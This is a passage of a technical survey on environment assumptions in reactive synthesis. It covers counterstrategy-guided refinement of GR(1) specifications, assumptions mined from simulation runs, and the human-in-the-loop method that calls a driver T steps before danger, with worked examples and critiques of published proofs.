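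A minimal assumption can also be defined without counting edges. Seshia asks for the weakest one, but sometimes no single assumption is the weakest. Suppose a robot must choose one of two doors and wait there until it opens. Assuming that the left door will eventually open is enough, and so is assuming that the right door will. A single weakest assumption would have to permit everything that either of these permits, so it could guarantee at most that one of the doors will eventually open. That isn't enough, because the robot wouldn't know which door to wait at.

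A logically weaker assumption can also implicitly restrict the system. For the arm, a natural assumption is that parts never arrive at two consecutive steps. A weaker one is "parts never arrive at two consecutive steps, or the arm at some point picks without being prompted". This still makes the specification realizable. But if the arm ever picks unprompted, the assumption is true whatever the belt does, so the arm has to cope even if a part arrives at every step. It can't, so the weaker assumption in effect bans unprompted picking.

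### Fairness for the remaining edges

Removing edges does not help against an environment that delays forever. Chatterjee and colleagues met this problem in a hardware design whose essence is a system that grants requests:

G(request → X F grant) ∧ G((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant)

Every request must eventually get a grant, but no grant may directly follow a cancel signal or another grant. The environment can force a violation by sending "cancel" at every step. No single "cancel" makes a violation certain, so the safety step removes nothing.

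Finding the right liveness assumption by hand is difficult. Assuming that cancel never comes works, but a system synthesized under that assumption would ignore the cancel signal. A weaker assumption is G(request → F ¬cancel), which means that cancel is low at the time of each request or at some later point. This fails if the system must choose its output before it sees the input. Suppose a request arrives with cancel low. If the system grants it at the next step, the environment can make a second request at that step, again with cancel low, and then cancel forever, so the second request is never granted. If the system doesn't grant at that step, the environment starts cancelling at once and the first request is never granted. Adding an X, to give G(request → X F ¬cancel), fixes the assumption.

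The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues adds *fairness* conditions to some of the environment's edges. If the play visits the start of a fair edge infinitely often, the environment must take that edge infinitely often. In the example, such a condition stops the environment from cancelling forever while a request is waiting.

The aim is again to use as few edges as possible, but this problem is NP-hard, so it probably has no efficient algorithm. The proof encodes 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where each clause offers three alternatives. Each variable gets two environment positions, one for "true" and one for "false", and each position has an edge to the goal. For each clause, the system chooses which of the three alternatives to visit. If only one fair edge per variable is allowed, choosing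 the fair edges amounts to assigning truth values, and the system wins exactly when that assignment satisfies every clause. A fast method for finding the smallest set of fair edges would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

Checking whether a given set of fair edges is sufficient is much easier. Chatterjee and colleagues replace the fair choices with random ones, because a random choice repeated forever takes every option infinitely often with probability 1. For goals of the form G F p, the check takes quadratic time. They use it to find a substitute for the smallest set. They start with all environment edges marked as fair and remove the marks one at a time, as long as the system can still win. Every edge in the resulting set is necessary, but a different set might be smaller.

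For the request example, the resulting assumption is weaker than "cancel is low again and again", and a synthesis tool built a working system from it. But it is not the weakest sufficient assumption, and it is an automaton that Chatterjee and colleagues could not express as an LTL formula. It is also a liveness assumption, which limits its use to a monitor.

### Refinement from counterstrategies

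Another group of methods produces formulas that engineers can read. When a GR(1) specification is unrealizable, a synthesis tool can compute a *counterstrategy*, a plan by which the environment forces a violation whatever the system does. Li, Dworkin and Seshia (2011) and Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, use it in a loop:

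1. Compute a counterstrategy.
2. Find a formula that is true of every trace the counterstrategy can produce.
3. Add the negation of this formula to the assumptions, which rules the counterstrategy out.
4. Test whether the specification is now realizable, and if not, start again.

Alur and colleagues show the first rounds on a variant of the request example. The environment controls "request" and "clear", and the system controls "grant" and "valid". As before, every request must eventually get a grant, and no grant may directly follow a clear or another grant. "Valid" must also be low whenever "clear" is high, and a grant with "valid" high must occur again and again. The first counterstrategy keeps "request" and "clear" high forever, so "valid" must stay low and a grant with "valid" high can never occur.

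Every trace of this counterstrategy satisfies "from some point on, `request` stays high". The negation of this property is `G F ¬request`, which means that `request` is low infinitely often. Adding this negation as an assumption rules out the counterstrategy, but the environment has another, in which it keeps `clear` high and varies `request`.

The next obvious assumption, that "clear" is low again and again, isn't enough either, because the environment can switch "clear" on and off at alternate steps. A high "clear" blocks "valid" in the same step and the grant in the next, so one of the two is always blocked. The system needs "clear" to stay low for two consecutive steps, again and again. With that assumption it can win, and the assumption about "request" is unnecessary.

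In general, the loop can leave redundant assumptions like these because each round responds only to the latest counterstrategy. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) address this problem with an algorithm that computes minimal refinements, in which no assumption is redundant.

The two original versions of the loop differ in how they find formulas. In Li, Dworkin and Seshia's version, an engineer who knows the environment writes templates, which are formulas with gaps for variables. The method fills the gaps in every possible way and keeps the formulas that are true of the counterstrategy. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables the engineer selects. Alur and colleagues derive the form of the formulas from the counterstrategy's graph, so the engineer only chooses the variables. The maximum number of candidates does not depend on that choice.

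A counterstrategy usually yields several candidate assumptions, any of which would rule out that counterstrategy. The algorithm of Alur and colleagues tries them breadth-first, up to a depth that the user sets. The specification is realizable under any assumption the algorithm returns, but the algorithm may fail to find an assumption that exists. It also can't determine which candidate is true of the real environment. The assumption "request is low again and again" is reasonable for some clients but not for others, so only someone who knows the clients can judge whether to adopt it.

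Sometimes the environment is another component that the same engineers are designing. *Pattern-Based Refinement of Assume-Guarantee Specifications in Reactive Synthesis*, a follow-up by Alur, Moarref and Topcu, refines the specifications of several components together. An assumption that one component needs can then become a guarantee of its neighbour, which engineers can enforce by design as well as monitor.

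### Learning from simulation runs

Game-based methods need a specification over a finite set of positions. An engine or a satellite has continuous dynamics, and engineers often have only a simulation model of it. A natural alternative is to run the model on many inputs, label each input good or bad by whether the output met the requirement, and learn a formula that separates the good inputs from the bad ones.

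In *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020) learn STL formulas in this way. Their algorithm goes through formulas with blank constants, such as "x stays below c between times a and b", from shortest to longest. For each formula, it tries a small grid of constants, usually 4 to 10 combinations, and computes the robustness of every input under each one. A standard decision-tree learner then looks for robustness thresholds that separate good inputs from bad ones. These thresholds always convert back into an STL formula, because requiring a robustness above 0.2 is the same as tightening the formula's limits by 0.2.

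If the formula classifies the inputs accurately enough, a second program, called a *falsifier*, searches for an input that satisfies the formula but makes the system violate its requirement. The algorithm adds any such counterexample to the bad inputs and resumes learning. If the falsifier finds none within its allotted number of simulations, the algorithm returns the formula.

Mohammadinejad and colleagues report three case studies.

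| Model | Requirement | Learned assumption | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillator | Output stays between −1 and 1 | G[0, 20](u₁ < 0 → G[0, 5] u₂ ≥ 0) | 100% | 6,084 s |
| Automatic transmission | Engine at most 4,500 rpm, speed at most 120 mph | G[240, 480] throttle < 40.4 | 98% | 28 s |
| Fuel control | Air-to-fuel ratio stays near its nominal value | G[0, 100] throttle angle < 61.2 | 100% | 13 s |

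The result for fuel control matches what engineers already knew, since the model switches at high throttle angles to a mode that allows a different ratio.

The oscillator example shows how much the learned formula depends on the sample. The oscillator was designed to misbehave if input u₂ falls below zero within 3 seconds of input u₁, but the learned formula requires a gap of 5 seconds. The sample contained no trace with a gap between 3 and 5 seconds, so both formulas fitted it perfectly. The falsifier can't correct this error because it only detects formulas that are too permissive. A monitor using the learned formula would raise false alarms for gaps between 3 and 5 seconds.

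In the transmission example, the remaining errors may be more serious. An accuracy of 98% on 300 test inputs means about six mistakes. The monitor raises a false alarm if the formula rejects a good input and misses a real danger if it accepts a bad one. Mohammadinejad and colleagues give only the overall accuracy, not how many mistakes were of each kind. The formula also permits full throttle at any time before 240, so it is probably valid only for inputs similar to those in the sample.

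Assumptions about inputs do let a monitor detect some problems earlier. Mohammadinejad and colleagues illustrate their definition with a model that only delays its input by one second. If the output must stay positive from time 1 to 100, the input must stay positive from time 0 to 99. A monitor on the input would therefore detect a problem one second before the output violates the requirement. In general, the slower a system reacts to its inputs, the more lead time such a monitor can provide.

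### Adding a proof to the learned assumption

A falsifier can miss counterexamples. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) therefore passes each learned assumption to a model checker, a program that tries to prove the requirement for every input that satisfies the assumption. The paper calls an assumption *sound* if the requirement holds for all these inputs, and more *informative* the more inputs it permits. Its tool, EPIcuRus, works on models in Simulink, a graphical language widely used for control systems.

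The tool learns assumptions by genetic programming. It starts with 500 random formulas, then recombines and mutates the better ones over 100 generations. Unlike the decision trees in an earlier version of the tool, the formulas can combine several signals arithmetically, as in "the sum of these two speeds stays below 0.0011". If some of the test inputs that satisfy a formula fail the requirement, the formula's score is the fraction of those inputs that pass. If all of them pass, the score is 1 plus the fraction of the whole test suite that satisfies the formula. For example, a formula satisfied by 100 of 300 test inputs, 95 of which pass, scores 0.95. A formula satisfied by only 40 inputs, all of which pass, ranks higher, with a score of about 1.13.

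For the evaluation, Gaaloul and colleagues started with 94 requirements of 12 models, 11 of which came from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. The model checker could not handle 27 of the requirements. Of the other 67, it proved 47 without any assumption and found one that no input satisfies. They combined the remaining 19 with different shapes of input signal to make 32 test problems, and ran each method 100 times on each problem, with a limit of one hour per run.

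| Method | Problems with a sound assumption in at least one run | Share of all runs with a sound assumption | Average share of inputs permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | 31 of 32 | 47.9% | about 50% |
| Decision trees | 26 of 32 | 46.7% | about 30% |
| Random search | 22 of 32 | 48.9% | about 42% |

Genetic programming solved the most problems and found the most permissive assumptions, but in a single run it was no more reliable than random search. One reason is that it tends to produce assumptions that are too permissive. In a model of two connected water tanks, the requirement holds if a certain input is below 0.58 or at least 2. One run of genetic programming returned "at most 0.5855 or at least 2.0065", which is very close but unsound because it allows values from 0.58 to 0.5855. A run of random search returned "at least 2.0259", which is sound but excludes all the permissible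 low values.

The industrial case was the attitude controller of ESAIL, a small satellite that tracks ships. When the satellite points almost exactly in the right direction, the controller should command at most 0.001 newton metres of torque around one axis, in either direction. This requirement fails for some inputs. Gaaloul and colleagues worked with the satellite's engineers to find the condition under which it holds, which is that a ten-term expression built from the satellite's rotation speeds and the momentum of its reaction wheels stays between −1 and 1. In the process, they found discrepancies between the model and the satellite's design documents, which the engineers then corrected.

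EPIcuRus recovered part of this condition. In 100 runs of up to five hours each, the two most influential terms appeared in 59 and 69 of the learned formulas for the lower limit, and in 88 and 74 for the upper limit. The other eight terms seldom appeared. For the lower limit, the learned coefficient of the most important term differed from its true value of 783 by 679 on average, although Gaaloul and colleagues describe the learned coefficients as not too different from the true ones. The formulas are more useful as hints about which signals matter than as alarm thresholds.

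The model checker could not prove any of these 100 formulas sound, nor could it settle the engineers' own condition. When Gaaloul and colleagues restricted the tool to simpler formulas, it found a provable assumption in about six hours, but one that permits fewer inputs. They wanted to explain why verification had failed, not to build a monitor. Even the full ten-term expression would take a monitor little computation to evaluate, because the controller already receives all the signals in it.

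### Assumptions that no environment can keep

Every method that searches for an assumption that makes a specification realizable has to avoid the trivial solution "false". Alur and colleagues avoid it by discarding every candidate that contradicts the existing assumptions.

But an assumption can be free of contradictions and still be useless. Suppose a vehicle must keep its lights on until a gate opens. This requirement is unrealizable because the gate may never open. Suppose we then add the assumption that the vehicle eventually turns its lights off. The assumption isn't contradictory, but the vehicle can make it false by leaving the lights on forever, and the controller is then correct even if the gate stays shut.

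Chatterjee and colleagues address this problem by requiring that the assumption be *realizable for the environment*, meaning that the environment has a strategy that keeps the assumption true whatever the system does. The assumptions they construct always meet this requirement if the specification can be satisfied at all. In *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) make the requirement part of the definition of an environment assumption. Checking whether an LTL formula meets it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same as synthesis itself.

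An assumption based on an ordinary map can require something that the environment can't enforce. Aminof and colleagues consider a robot in a building, with rules such as "if the robot is in Room 1 and moves, it is next in Room 1 or Room 4". Assuming that every step follows the map also means assuming that the robot attempts only moves the map allows, but the robot chooses which moves to attempt. They therefore change the assumption so that it stops applying as soon as the robot attempts an impossible move. A monitor that used the original assumption would report the robot's mistake as a violation by the environment.

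In a larger specification, the fault often lies in a combination of assumptions. Suppose a drone's designers assume that every commanded flight ends in arrival and that the drone never arrives in a closed cell. Each assumption is reasonable, but a controller can make it impossible for both to hold by commanding a flight to a closed cell. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* calls specifications *non-well-separated* if a controller can satisfy them by preventing the environment from keeping its assumptions. The paper's algorithms show how the controller could do this and find a minimal set of assumptions responsible. For the drone, that set would contain both assumptions, and limiting the first to open cells would solve the problem. The test by Conner and colleagues, which replaces the guarantees with an unreachable goal, detects the same kind of defect.

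Learned assumptions refer only to a controller's inputs, but in operation, those inputs depend on the controller's earlier outputs. For example, the satellite's rotation speed is an input to the attitude controller, and the controller's torque commands change it. A controller could therefore drive the system out of the range in which its own guarantee holds, and a test of the controller in isolation would not show this.

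If the environment must be able to keep the assumption, the controller could be required to handle either every trace on which the assumption is true or only the traces that can arise when the environment follows a strategy certain to keep it. Aminof and colleagues show that these requirements are different, and the difference matters for monitoring.

Their abstract counterexample can be illustrated with a person and a robot. In each round, the person decides whether to step in front of the robot, and the robot then decides whether to stand still. The assumption is that people step out only when the robot stands still. The goal is that the robot moves aside whenever someone steps out. Because the robot decides second, a person can be certain of keeping the assumption only by never stepping out. Against such people, a robot that always stands still achieves its goal. But if someone takes the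 risk and steps out, the robot's standing still makes the assumption true and the goal fail. The monitor raises no alarm, since it checks only whether the assumption is true of the trace.

A controller synthesized for the plain implication "assumption → goal" avoids this gap, because it must achieve the goal on every trace where the assumption is true. Aminof and colleagues prove that such a controller exists whenever one exists for the less demanding requirement. In the example, this controller makes the robot move aside.

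## Building warning time into the assumption

The safety assumption that Chatterjee and colleagues compute fails only when a violation of the guarantee is already certain. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) changed the search so that the assumption fails at least T steps before danger, for a T the engineer chooses. The method is meant for cars that usually drive themselves but sometimes need the driver. It starts from an unrealizable specification and produces an extra assumption, a controller that works as long as the assumption holds, and a monitor that calls the driver when the assumption fails. Seshia, a co-author, later took his definition of a prescient assumption from this work.

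### Four criteria for calling the driver

In 2013 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration described a level of automation at which the car handles everything in certain conditions and the driver only has to be available for occasional control. The driver must then get a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". Li and colleagues turned this description into requirements for a system with three parts: an auto-controller that drives, a human operator who can take over at any moment, and an advisory controller that decides when to call the operator. They require the system to be:

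- *monitoring*: the advisory controller decides from the trace so far, including the environment's latest move, and does not rely on predictions;
- *minimally intervening*: it keeps down a cost that combines the probability that a failure follows the call with the burden on the operator;
- *prescient*: it calls the operator at least T transitions before the auto-controller could reach an unsafe state;
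- *conditionally correct*: the auto-controller is never in an unsafe state before the call, and it stays out of unsafe states for another T − 1 transitions afterwards.

Calling the operator early lowers one part of the cost, the chance of a failure, because the environment would have to make several more bad moves in a row to cause one. But it raises the other part, the time the operator spends driving.

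### From a counterstrategy to an assumption

If the specification is realizable, the method synthesizes an ordinary controller and never needs the driver. Otherwise it goes through these steps:

1. Compute a counterstrategy and draw it as a graph. Each node is a position in the game (the current inputs and outputs) together with whatever the counterstrategy has to remember. Each edge is a move from the counterstrategy followed by a legal reply from the system.
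2. Mark the *failure-prone* nodes. Some are dead ends, where the environment's next move leaves the system no legal reply, so a safety guarantee breaks. Others are on a cycle, where the environment can keep the game going round forever, so a liveness guarantee breaks.
3. Contract each group of connected cycles into a single node, so that the graph has no cycles left.
4. Delete every node that is within T − 1 steps of a failure-prone node. For T = 1, these are just the failure-prone nodes themselves.
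5. Give each edge a weight.
6. Find a *minimum cut*, the cheapest set of edges whose removal separates the starting nodes from the deleted ones.
7. Turn each cut edge into a formula G(a → ¬X b), where a describes the position at the start of the edge and b the environment's move.
8. Add all these formulas to the assumptions, synthesize the auto-controller, and build a monitor that raises the alarm when any of the formulas fails.

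Like the refinement loop of Alur and colleagues, the method repeats the process if another counterstrategy remains.

The weight of an edge from node qᵢ to node qⱼ is

w(qᵢ, qⱼ) = 1, if qⱼ is failure-prone
w(qᵢ, qⱼ) = pen(qᵢ) × len(qᵢ) / c(qᵢ), otherwise

Here c(qᵢ) is the number of legal moves the environment has at qᵢ. Li and colleagues assume that these moves are equally likely, so each has probability 1/c(qᵢ). len(qᵢ) is the length of the shortest path from qᵢ to a failure-prone node, and it represents the time the operator would have to spend in control. The engineer sets the penalty pen(qᵢ), which must be small enough to keep the weight below 1. An edge that leads straight into a failure-prone node therefore always adds the most weight to a cut.

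A made-up example shows how the weights and T interact. A warehouse robot drives along an aisle. In the counterstrategy, a pallet truck enters the aisle, takes the left or right side, and then stops in front of the robot. If the truck then reverses, the robot has no legal reply. The environment has four legal moves while the aisle is clear and eight once the truck is in it, and the penalty is 1.

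| Moment of the alarm | Edges to cut | Total weight | Possible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck enters the aisle | 1 | 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 | T = 1, 2 or 3 |
| Truck takes a side | 2 | 2 × 2/8 = 0.5 | T = 1 or 2 |
| Truck stops in front of the robot | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | T = 1 |

For T = 1 and T = 2, the minimum cut places the alarm at the point where the truck takes a side. For T = 3, only the first row is possible. T = 4 is impossible because the robot can be trapped three steps after the start.

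The nodes deleted in step 4 have to become the far side of the cut, with the edges that lead into them kept. Deleting a node normally deletes those edges too, and for T = 3 this would leave the "clear" node with no edges to cut. The smallest example in the paper requires the same reading, because all the edges cut there lead directly into a failure-prone node.

Minimum cuts are easy to compute, unlike the smallest set of fair edges that Chatterjee and colleagues looked for. The method avoids fairness conditions by treating entry into a cycle as the failure, so even a threat to a liveness guarantee leads to a safety assumption, whose violation a monitor can detect. Sadigh adds in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017) that engineers can choose how cautious to be. Cuts near the start protect against everything that could follow, but they restrict the environment more than cuts near the failure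 do.

Each formula has the same form as the assumption about the pedestrian crossing, so the monitor needs to store only one bit for it. Li and colleagues call such a monitor stateless. *Incorporating Monitors in Reactive Synthesis without Paying the Price* (2021), which combines hand-written monitors with synthesized controllers, explains that a controller starting in the middle of a run can rely on assumptions of this form without knowing whether they held earlier. This would also help a car that takes control back from its driver.

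But the formulas leave out the counterstrategy's memory, so if a move is dangerous after one history and harmless after another, the monitor raises the alarm in both cases.

### Three cars on ten squares

The main example in the paper is a car A that has to follow a car B while a third car, C, may get in the way. The road has two lanes of five squares each, and all the cars drive to the right. They start in these positions:

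| Lane | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lane | 2 | 4 (car A) | 6 (car B) | 8 | 10 |
| Second lane | 1 (car C) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

In each step, cars A and C can advance by up to two squares and car B by one. No two cars may occupy the same square, and cars right next to each other may not cross paths. Car A can see two squares ahead unless another car blocks its view. Its goal is never to lose sight of car B:

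G(A sees B → X (A sees B))

No controller can guarantee this. Suppose car C advances to square 5 while car B moves to 8 and car A follows to 6. Once car B moves on, car C can cut in from 5 to 8 and block car A's view. Car A can't escape to square 7 because it would have to cross car C's path. Li and colleagues find that car C can force a violation in one step from exactly two positions. In both, car C is at 5 and car B is at 8, and car A is at either 4 or 6.

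For T = 1 their algorithm returns an assumption with three parts, where p stands for a car's position:

G((p_A = 4 ∧ p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 1) → ¬X (p_B = 8 ∧ p_C = 5))
G((p_A = 4 ∧ p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 1) → ¬X (p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 3))
G((p_A = 4 ∧ p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 1) → ¬X (p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 5))

All three parts refer to the first move from the starting position. The first part forbids the move that leads directly to one of the two dangerous positions. The other two apply when car B stays still and car C advances one or two squares. Neither move lets car C force a violation at the next step, so in both cases the alarm comes earlier than T = 1 requires.

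The second part would make the car call the driver too readily. If car B waits for one step and car C rolls forward by one square, the advisory controller calls the driver. The survey by Bloem and colleagues says the controller tracks whether the environment follows the counterstrategy, which prevents alarms when the environment is not fully adversarial. But the monitor checks only one move at a time, and an ordinary driver can easily make a single move that also fits this worst-case plan.

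Seshia notes that the formulas could cover a window of k steps instead of two. The alarm could then wait until the environment had made several moves of the plan in a row. This would reduce false alarms, but the cut would have to allow for the steps spent waiting.

### How many steps the driver has

The number T overstates the time before the system is in danger. The monitor raises the alarm when it sees the environment make a forbidden move, so by then the first of the T steps is already under way. For the pallet truck and T = 2, the steps are as follows:

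| Step | Event in the aisle | In general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The truck takes a side, and the monitor raises the alarm | Alarm |
| 2 | The truck stops in front of the robot | Earliest failure-prone position: step T |
| 3 | The truck reverses, and the robot has no legal reply | Earliest breach of a safety guarantee: step T + 1 |

After the alarm, the system takes at least T − 1 steps to reach a failure-prone position and at least T steps to breach a safety guarantee. With T = 1, it may enter a failure-prone position on the same step as the alarm. An engineer who wants the driver to have T full steps before the system can reach such a position must run the algorithm with T + 1.

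The number of steps needed depends on how long each step lasts. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, not counting the time to understand the traffic and steer. If a step lasts half a second, a driver needs T = 5 to have 2.5 seconds before the breach, and T = 6 to have 2.5 seconds before the failure-prone position.

The steps in the car-following example have no stated duration. If the squares were 10 metres long and car C could travel at 20 m/s, each step would take one second. The alarm could then come one second before car A loses sight of car B, which is enough only for the fastest-reacting drivers in the cited range.

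Violations of liveness guarantees never happen at a definite step, so the warning time is measured instead to the point where the game enters a cycle. The alarm comes at least T − 1 steps before that. Li and colleagues assume for simplicity that the environment then follows the counterstrategy forever. A real environment may leave the cycle, in which case the driver will have taken over unnecessarily.

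It is also unclear what the driver can do with the time. A counterstrategy defeats every sequence of legal outputs, and in the formal model the human operator has the same inputs and outputs as the auto-controller. If the other cars follow the counterstrategy, the driver can't uphold the guarantee either. Handing over control helps if the other cars deviate from the counterstrategy, or if the driver knows or can do something that the specification leaves out. For example, a driver may recognize the street and know where car B is going. The driver may also decide that losing car B is acceptable and concentrate on avoiding a collision.

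When the uncontrolled part of the environment is a person who will listen, a system could advise them before they make a bad move. The algorithm in *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (2015) produces an adviser that lists the inputs the person should currently avoid, while restricting the person as little as possible. This would suit the driver of the pallet truck if the robot can talk to them, but a car can't tell strangers on the road which squares to avoid.

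### The theorem and its conditions

Li and colleagues sketch a proof of their theorem that, for any GR(1) specification and any T, the algorithm produces either a fully autonomous controller or a human-in-the-loop controller that meets all four criteria. The main argument is that a cut edge always starts at a node that step 4 did not delete, and every such node is at least T steps from failure. Two conditions appear only in footnotes, and a third is missing.

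The first condition is that all failure-prone nodes are at least T steps from the start. If one is closer, step 4 deletes a starting node, and no cut can separate the start from the danger. The car-following example meets this condition only up to T = 1, because a single move takes the cars from their starting squares to a position in which car C can force a violation. From those starting squares, the algorithm can't give the driver a second step of warning, however much the engineer restricts the environment.

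The second condition is that the counterstrategy is optimal, so it forces a violation as quickly as possible. The algorithm measures all distances in a graph that contains only one counterstrategy's moves. Suppose the pallet truck could also swing across the aisle and box the robot in as soon as the robot enters. If the counterstrategy uses the slower plan, the algorithm counts three steps from the clear aisle to the failure-prone position. After the alarm, the truck can switch to the faster plan, and the robot loses the guaranteed warning time.

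The missing condition concerns the T − 1 steps after the alarm, when the auto-controller is supposed to keep driving correctly while the operator gets ready. Step 8 synthesizes this controller from an implication whose left-hand side is the mined assumption, so once that assumption fails, the controller may do anything, like the flight control system of Bloem and colleagues after the 101st plane arrives.

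According to the proof sketch, no failure-prone position is within reach during those steps. But the graph contains only legal replies by the system, so the argument depends on the controller continuing to obey its safety rules, which the synthesis step does not enforce. In the car-following example, the controller could drive into car B right after the alarm and still satisfy its specification. With an optimal counterstrategy, a legal reply exists at each of these steps, so an engineer could repair the method by requiring the controller to choose one even after the alarm.

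The weights affect only the claim that the controller is minimally intervening. If real drivers don't choose their moves at random, the warning time is still valid, but the cut may be in the wrong place. The definition of c is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues define it using the moves in the counterstrategy, but they count every legal move in their small example, as the table for the pallet truck does.

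Even if the environment does move at random, a minimum cut need not minimize the number of alarms. The weight of an edge depends on what happens at its starting node, not on how often the system reaches that node. In the aisle, the truck enters with probability 1/4 and then takes a side with probability 2/8. An alarm at the second event is therefore a quarter as likely as an alarm at the first, but the cost of its cut is two thirds as high. The theorem is still correct in a narrow sense, because it guarantees minimal intervention only "with respect to the cost function".

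### A mined assumption that contradicts a given one

The smallest example in the paper shows a more serious problem. It has one input x, one output y, and the assumption G F ¬x, which means that x is low infinitely often. The system must guarantee G(¬x → ¬y), which means that y is low whenever x is, and G F y, which means that y is high infinitely often. The environment wins by keeping x low forever, because y then has to stay low too.

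The counterstrategy graph has three starting nodes, one for each combination of x and y that the first guarantee permits. From each of them, an edge leads to a node where x and y are low, and this node has an edge to itself. That makes it failure-prone. For T = 1, the only way to separate it from the starting nodes is to cut all three edges, each of which has a weight of 1. Li and colleagues accordingly obtain

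G((x ∧ y) → ¬X ¬x) ∧ G((¬x ∧ ¬y) → ¬X ¬x) ∧ G((x ∧ ¬y) → ¬X ¬x)

Each part ends by requiring x to be high at the next step. Together, the three parts cover every position that can occur while the system obeys its first guarantee. So if the system obeys this guarantee, x must be high at every step after the first, and the environment can't also satisfy the given assumption that x is low again and again.

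The new specification is therefore realizable because its assumptions can't all hold, so even a controller that never raises y satisfies it. The monitor wouldn't be useful either, because it raises the alarm as soon as x is low at any step after the first, and the given assumption implies that this will happen in every run. Li and colleagues present the formula as an assumption that a system can monitor at run time, but they don't mention the conflict.

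The second part of the formula would have been enough alone. Because y is low whenever x is, this part means that x is never low twice in a row. The system can then raise y at least every other step, and x can still be low again and again, for example on alternate steps. The algorithm misses this solution because its graph has two nodes with x and y low, one at the start and one on the cycle. They differ only in the counterstrategy's memory, which the formula doesn't refer to. When the second part forbids the move from the starting node, it therefore also forbids the move that keeps the cycle going. The minimum cut can't account for this because step 3 has already contracted the cycle.

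Checking only whether the assumptions are consistent would not detect the conflict, because the given and mined assumptions both hold on a trace where x is always low and y is always high. That trace breaks the system's first guarantee at every step, but the check ignores guarantees. The test by Conner and colleagues detects the conflict because the system can win even with an unreachable goal, by keeping y low and so forcing the environment to break one of its assumptions.

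Such defects also occur in practice. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a forklift that sometimes stopped and did not move again under its synthesized controller. The specification allowed the system to force the environment to violate its assumptions. To understand why the forklift stopped, the engineers had to trace the controller's transitions back to the specification, and they wrote that an automatic check for such cases would have helped.

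Another remedy is to require, as Chatterjee and colleagues do, that the environment be able to keep the assumption. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2016) gives an algorithm that finds optimal assumptions of this type. If the T-step cut applied the same requirement to the given and mined assumptions together, it would reject the formula for x and y.

### Graph size, grids and sensors

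The method has to build the counterstrategy graph node by node because every edge needs its own weight. Three cars on ten squares have at most 1,000 arrangements, not counting the counterstrategy's memory, and four cars on a hundred squares have up to 100 million. Synthesis tools often represent large sets of positions symbolically instead of listing them, and in 2014 Li and colleagues planned to look for a symbolic version of their algorithm. Sadigh still described this as future work in 2017, and Seshia still listed the explicit graph as a limitation in 2019. The published applications are correspondingly small. Besides the three cars, Li's *Specification Mining* (2013) covers a hallway divided into a grid.

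The method is also limited to settings where it makes sense to divide the world into discrete positions for planning, as Seshia points out. On a real road, car C can be halfway between two squares, and the monitor has to assign it to one of them. The choice of grid also affects the warning time. With longer steps, the same T corresponds to more seconds, but the monitor checks for changes less often.

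Sadigh describes later work with several colleagues that synthesizes controllers from STL specifications without a grid. Their algorithm first finds control inputs that satisfy the specification against one possible behaviour of the environment. It then searches for the behaviour that minimizes the robustness under these inputs. If the robustness is negative, the algorithm adds this behaviour to a list and looks for inputs that satisfy the specification against every behaviour on the list. It stops when the worst behaviour it can find no longer makes the robustness negative, or when no such inputs exist.

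The size of the resulting optimization problem grows only linearly with the number of variables in the system, whereas a grid typically grows exponentially. But the engineer has to supply the environment assumption, and the algorithm has no equivalent of the T-step cut. Seshia sees related work on repairing STL specifications as a starting point for extending his approach, but says those methods can't yet handle highly adversarial environments.

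The third limitation that Seshia admits is a highly simplified sensor model. This matters in the car-following example, where car A can see only squares 3, 4, 5 and 6 at the start because car B blocks part of its view. All three parts of the mined assumption begin with the condition that car C is on square 1, which is behind car A. The monitor therefore needs a position that car A's own sensors can't supply.

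A monitor limited to what car A can see would have to raise an alarm whenever car C first appears on square 3 or 5, wherever it came from. This would make the assumption stronger, because it would also forbid the harmless case where car C advances to square 3 while car B moves ahead.

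## Why weak assumptions, cheap monitors and early warnings conflict

In the car-following example, car A could not see square 1, so its monitor had to enforce a stronger assumption than the one the algorithm had found. Seshia's three requirements often conflict in this way. Weakening the assumption, reducing the monitor's overhead or raising the alarm earlier usually makes it harder to meet one of the other two requirements.

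### The order from strong to weak

In the example of the robot and the two doors, neither assumption is weaker than the other, because each permits traces that the other forbids. The same is true of many pairs of assumptions.

A system that keeps its guarantee under one assumption also keeps it under any stronger one, because strengthening an assumption only removes traces. Engineers can therefore strengthen an assumption without losing the proof, as long as the environment can still satisfy it. But the system could have handled each trace they remove, and that trace now counts as a violation of the assumption. For example, a delivery robot that keeps its guarantee when nobody in the corridor runs also keeps it when nobody is in the corridor, but under the stronger assumption it could work only at night, when the corridor is empty.

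### What a weaker assumption costs

The pedestrian crossing shows the cost in memory. At 200 steps per second, each assumption in this table is weaker than the one above it:

| Assumption | Memory |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever steps out | none |
| Nobody steps out within one second after a red step | 8 bits |
| Nobody steps out exactly one second after a red step | 200 bits |
| Anything may happen | none |

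The last row shows that the pattern is not a general law. The memory a monitor needs depends on how complicated the boundary between permitted and forbidden traces is. That boundary is simple for the strongest and weakest assumptions, and the useful ones lie between these extremes.

Even a small processor can store 200 bits, but car makers have reasons to keep monitors simple. According to an interview study with practitioners, *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), many automotive software components run on embedded computers with limited resources. Engineers must also keep a machine-learning component from interfering with the safety-critical monitor that checks it, which complicates the design.

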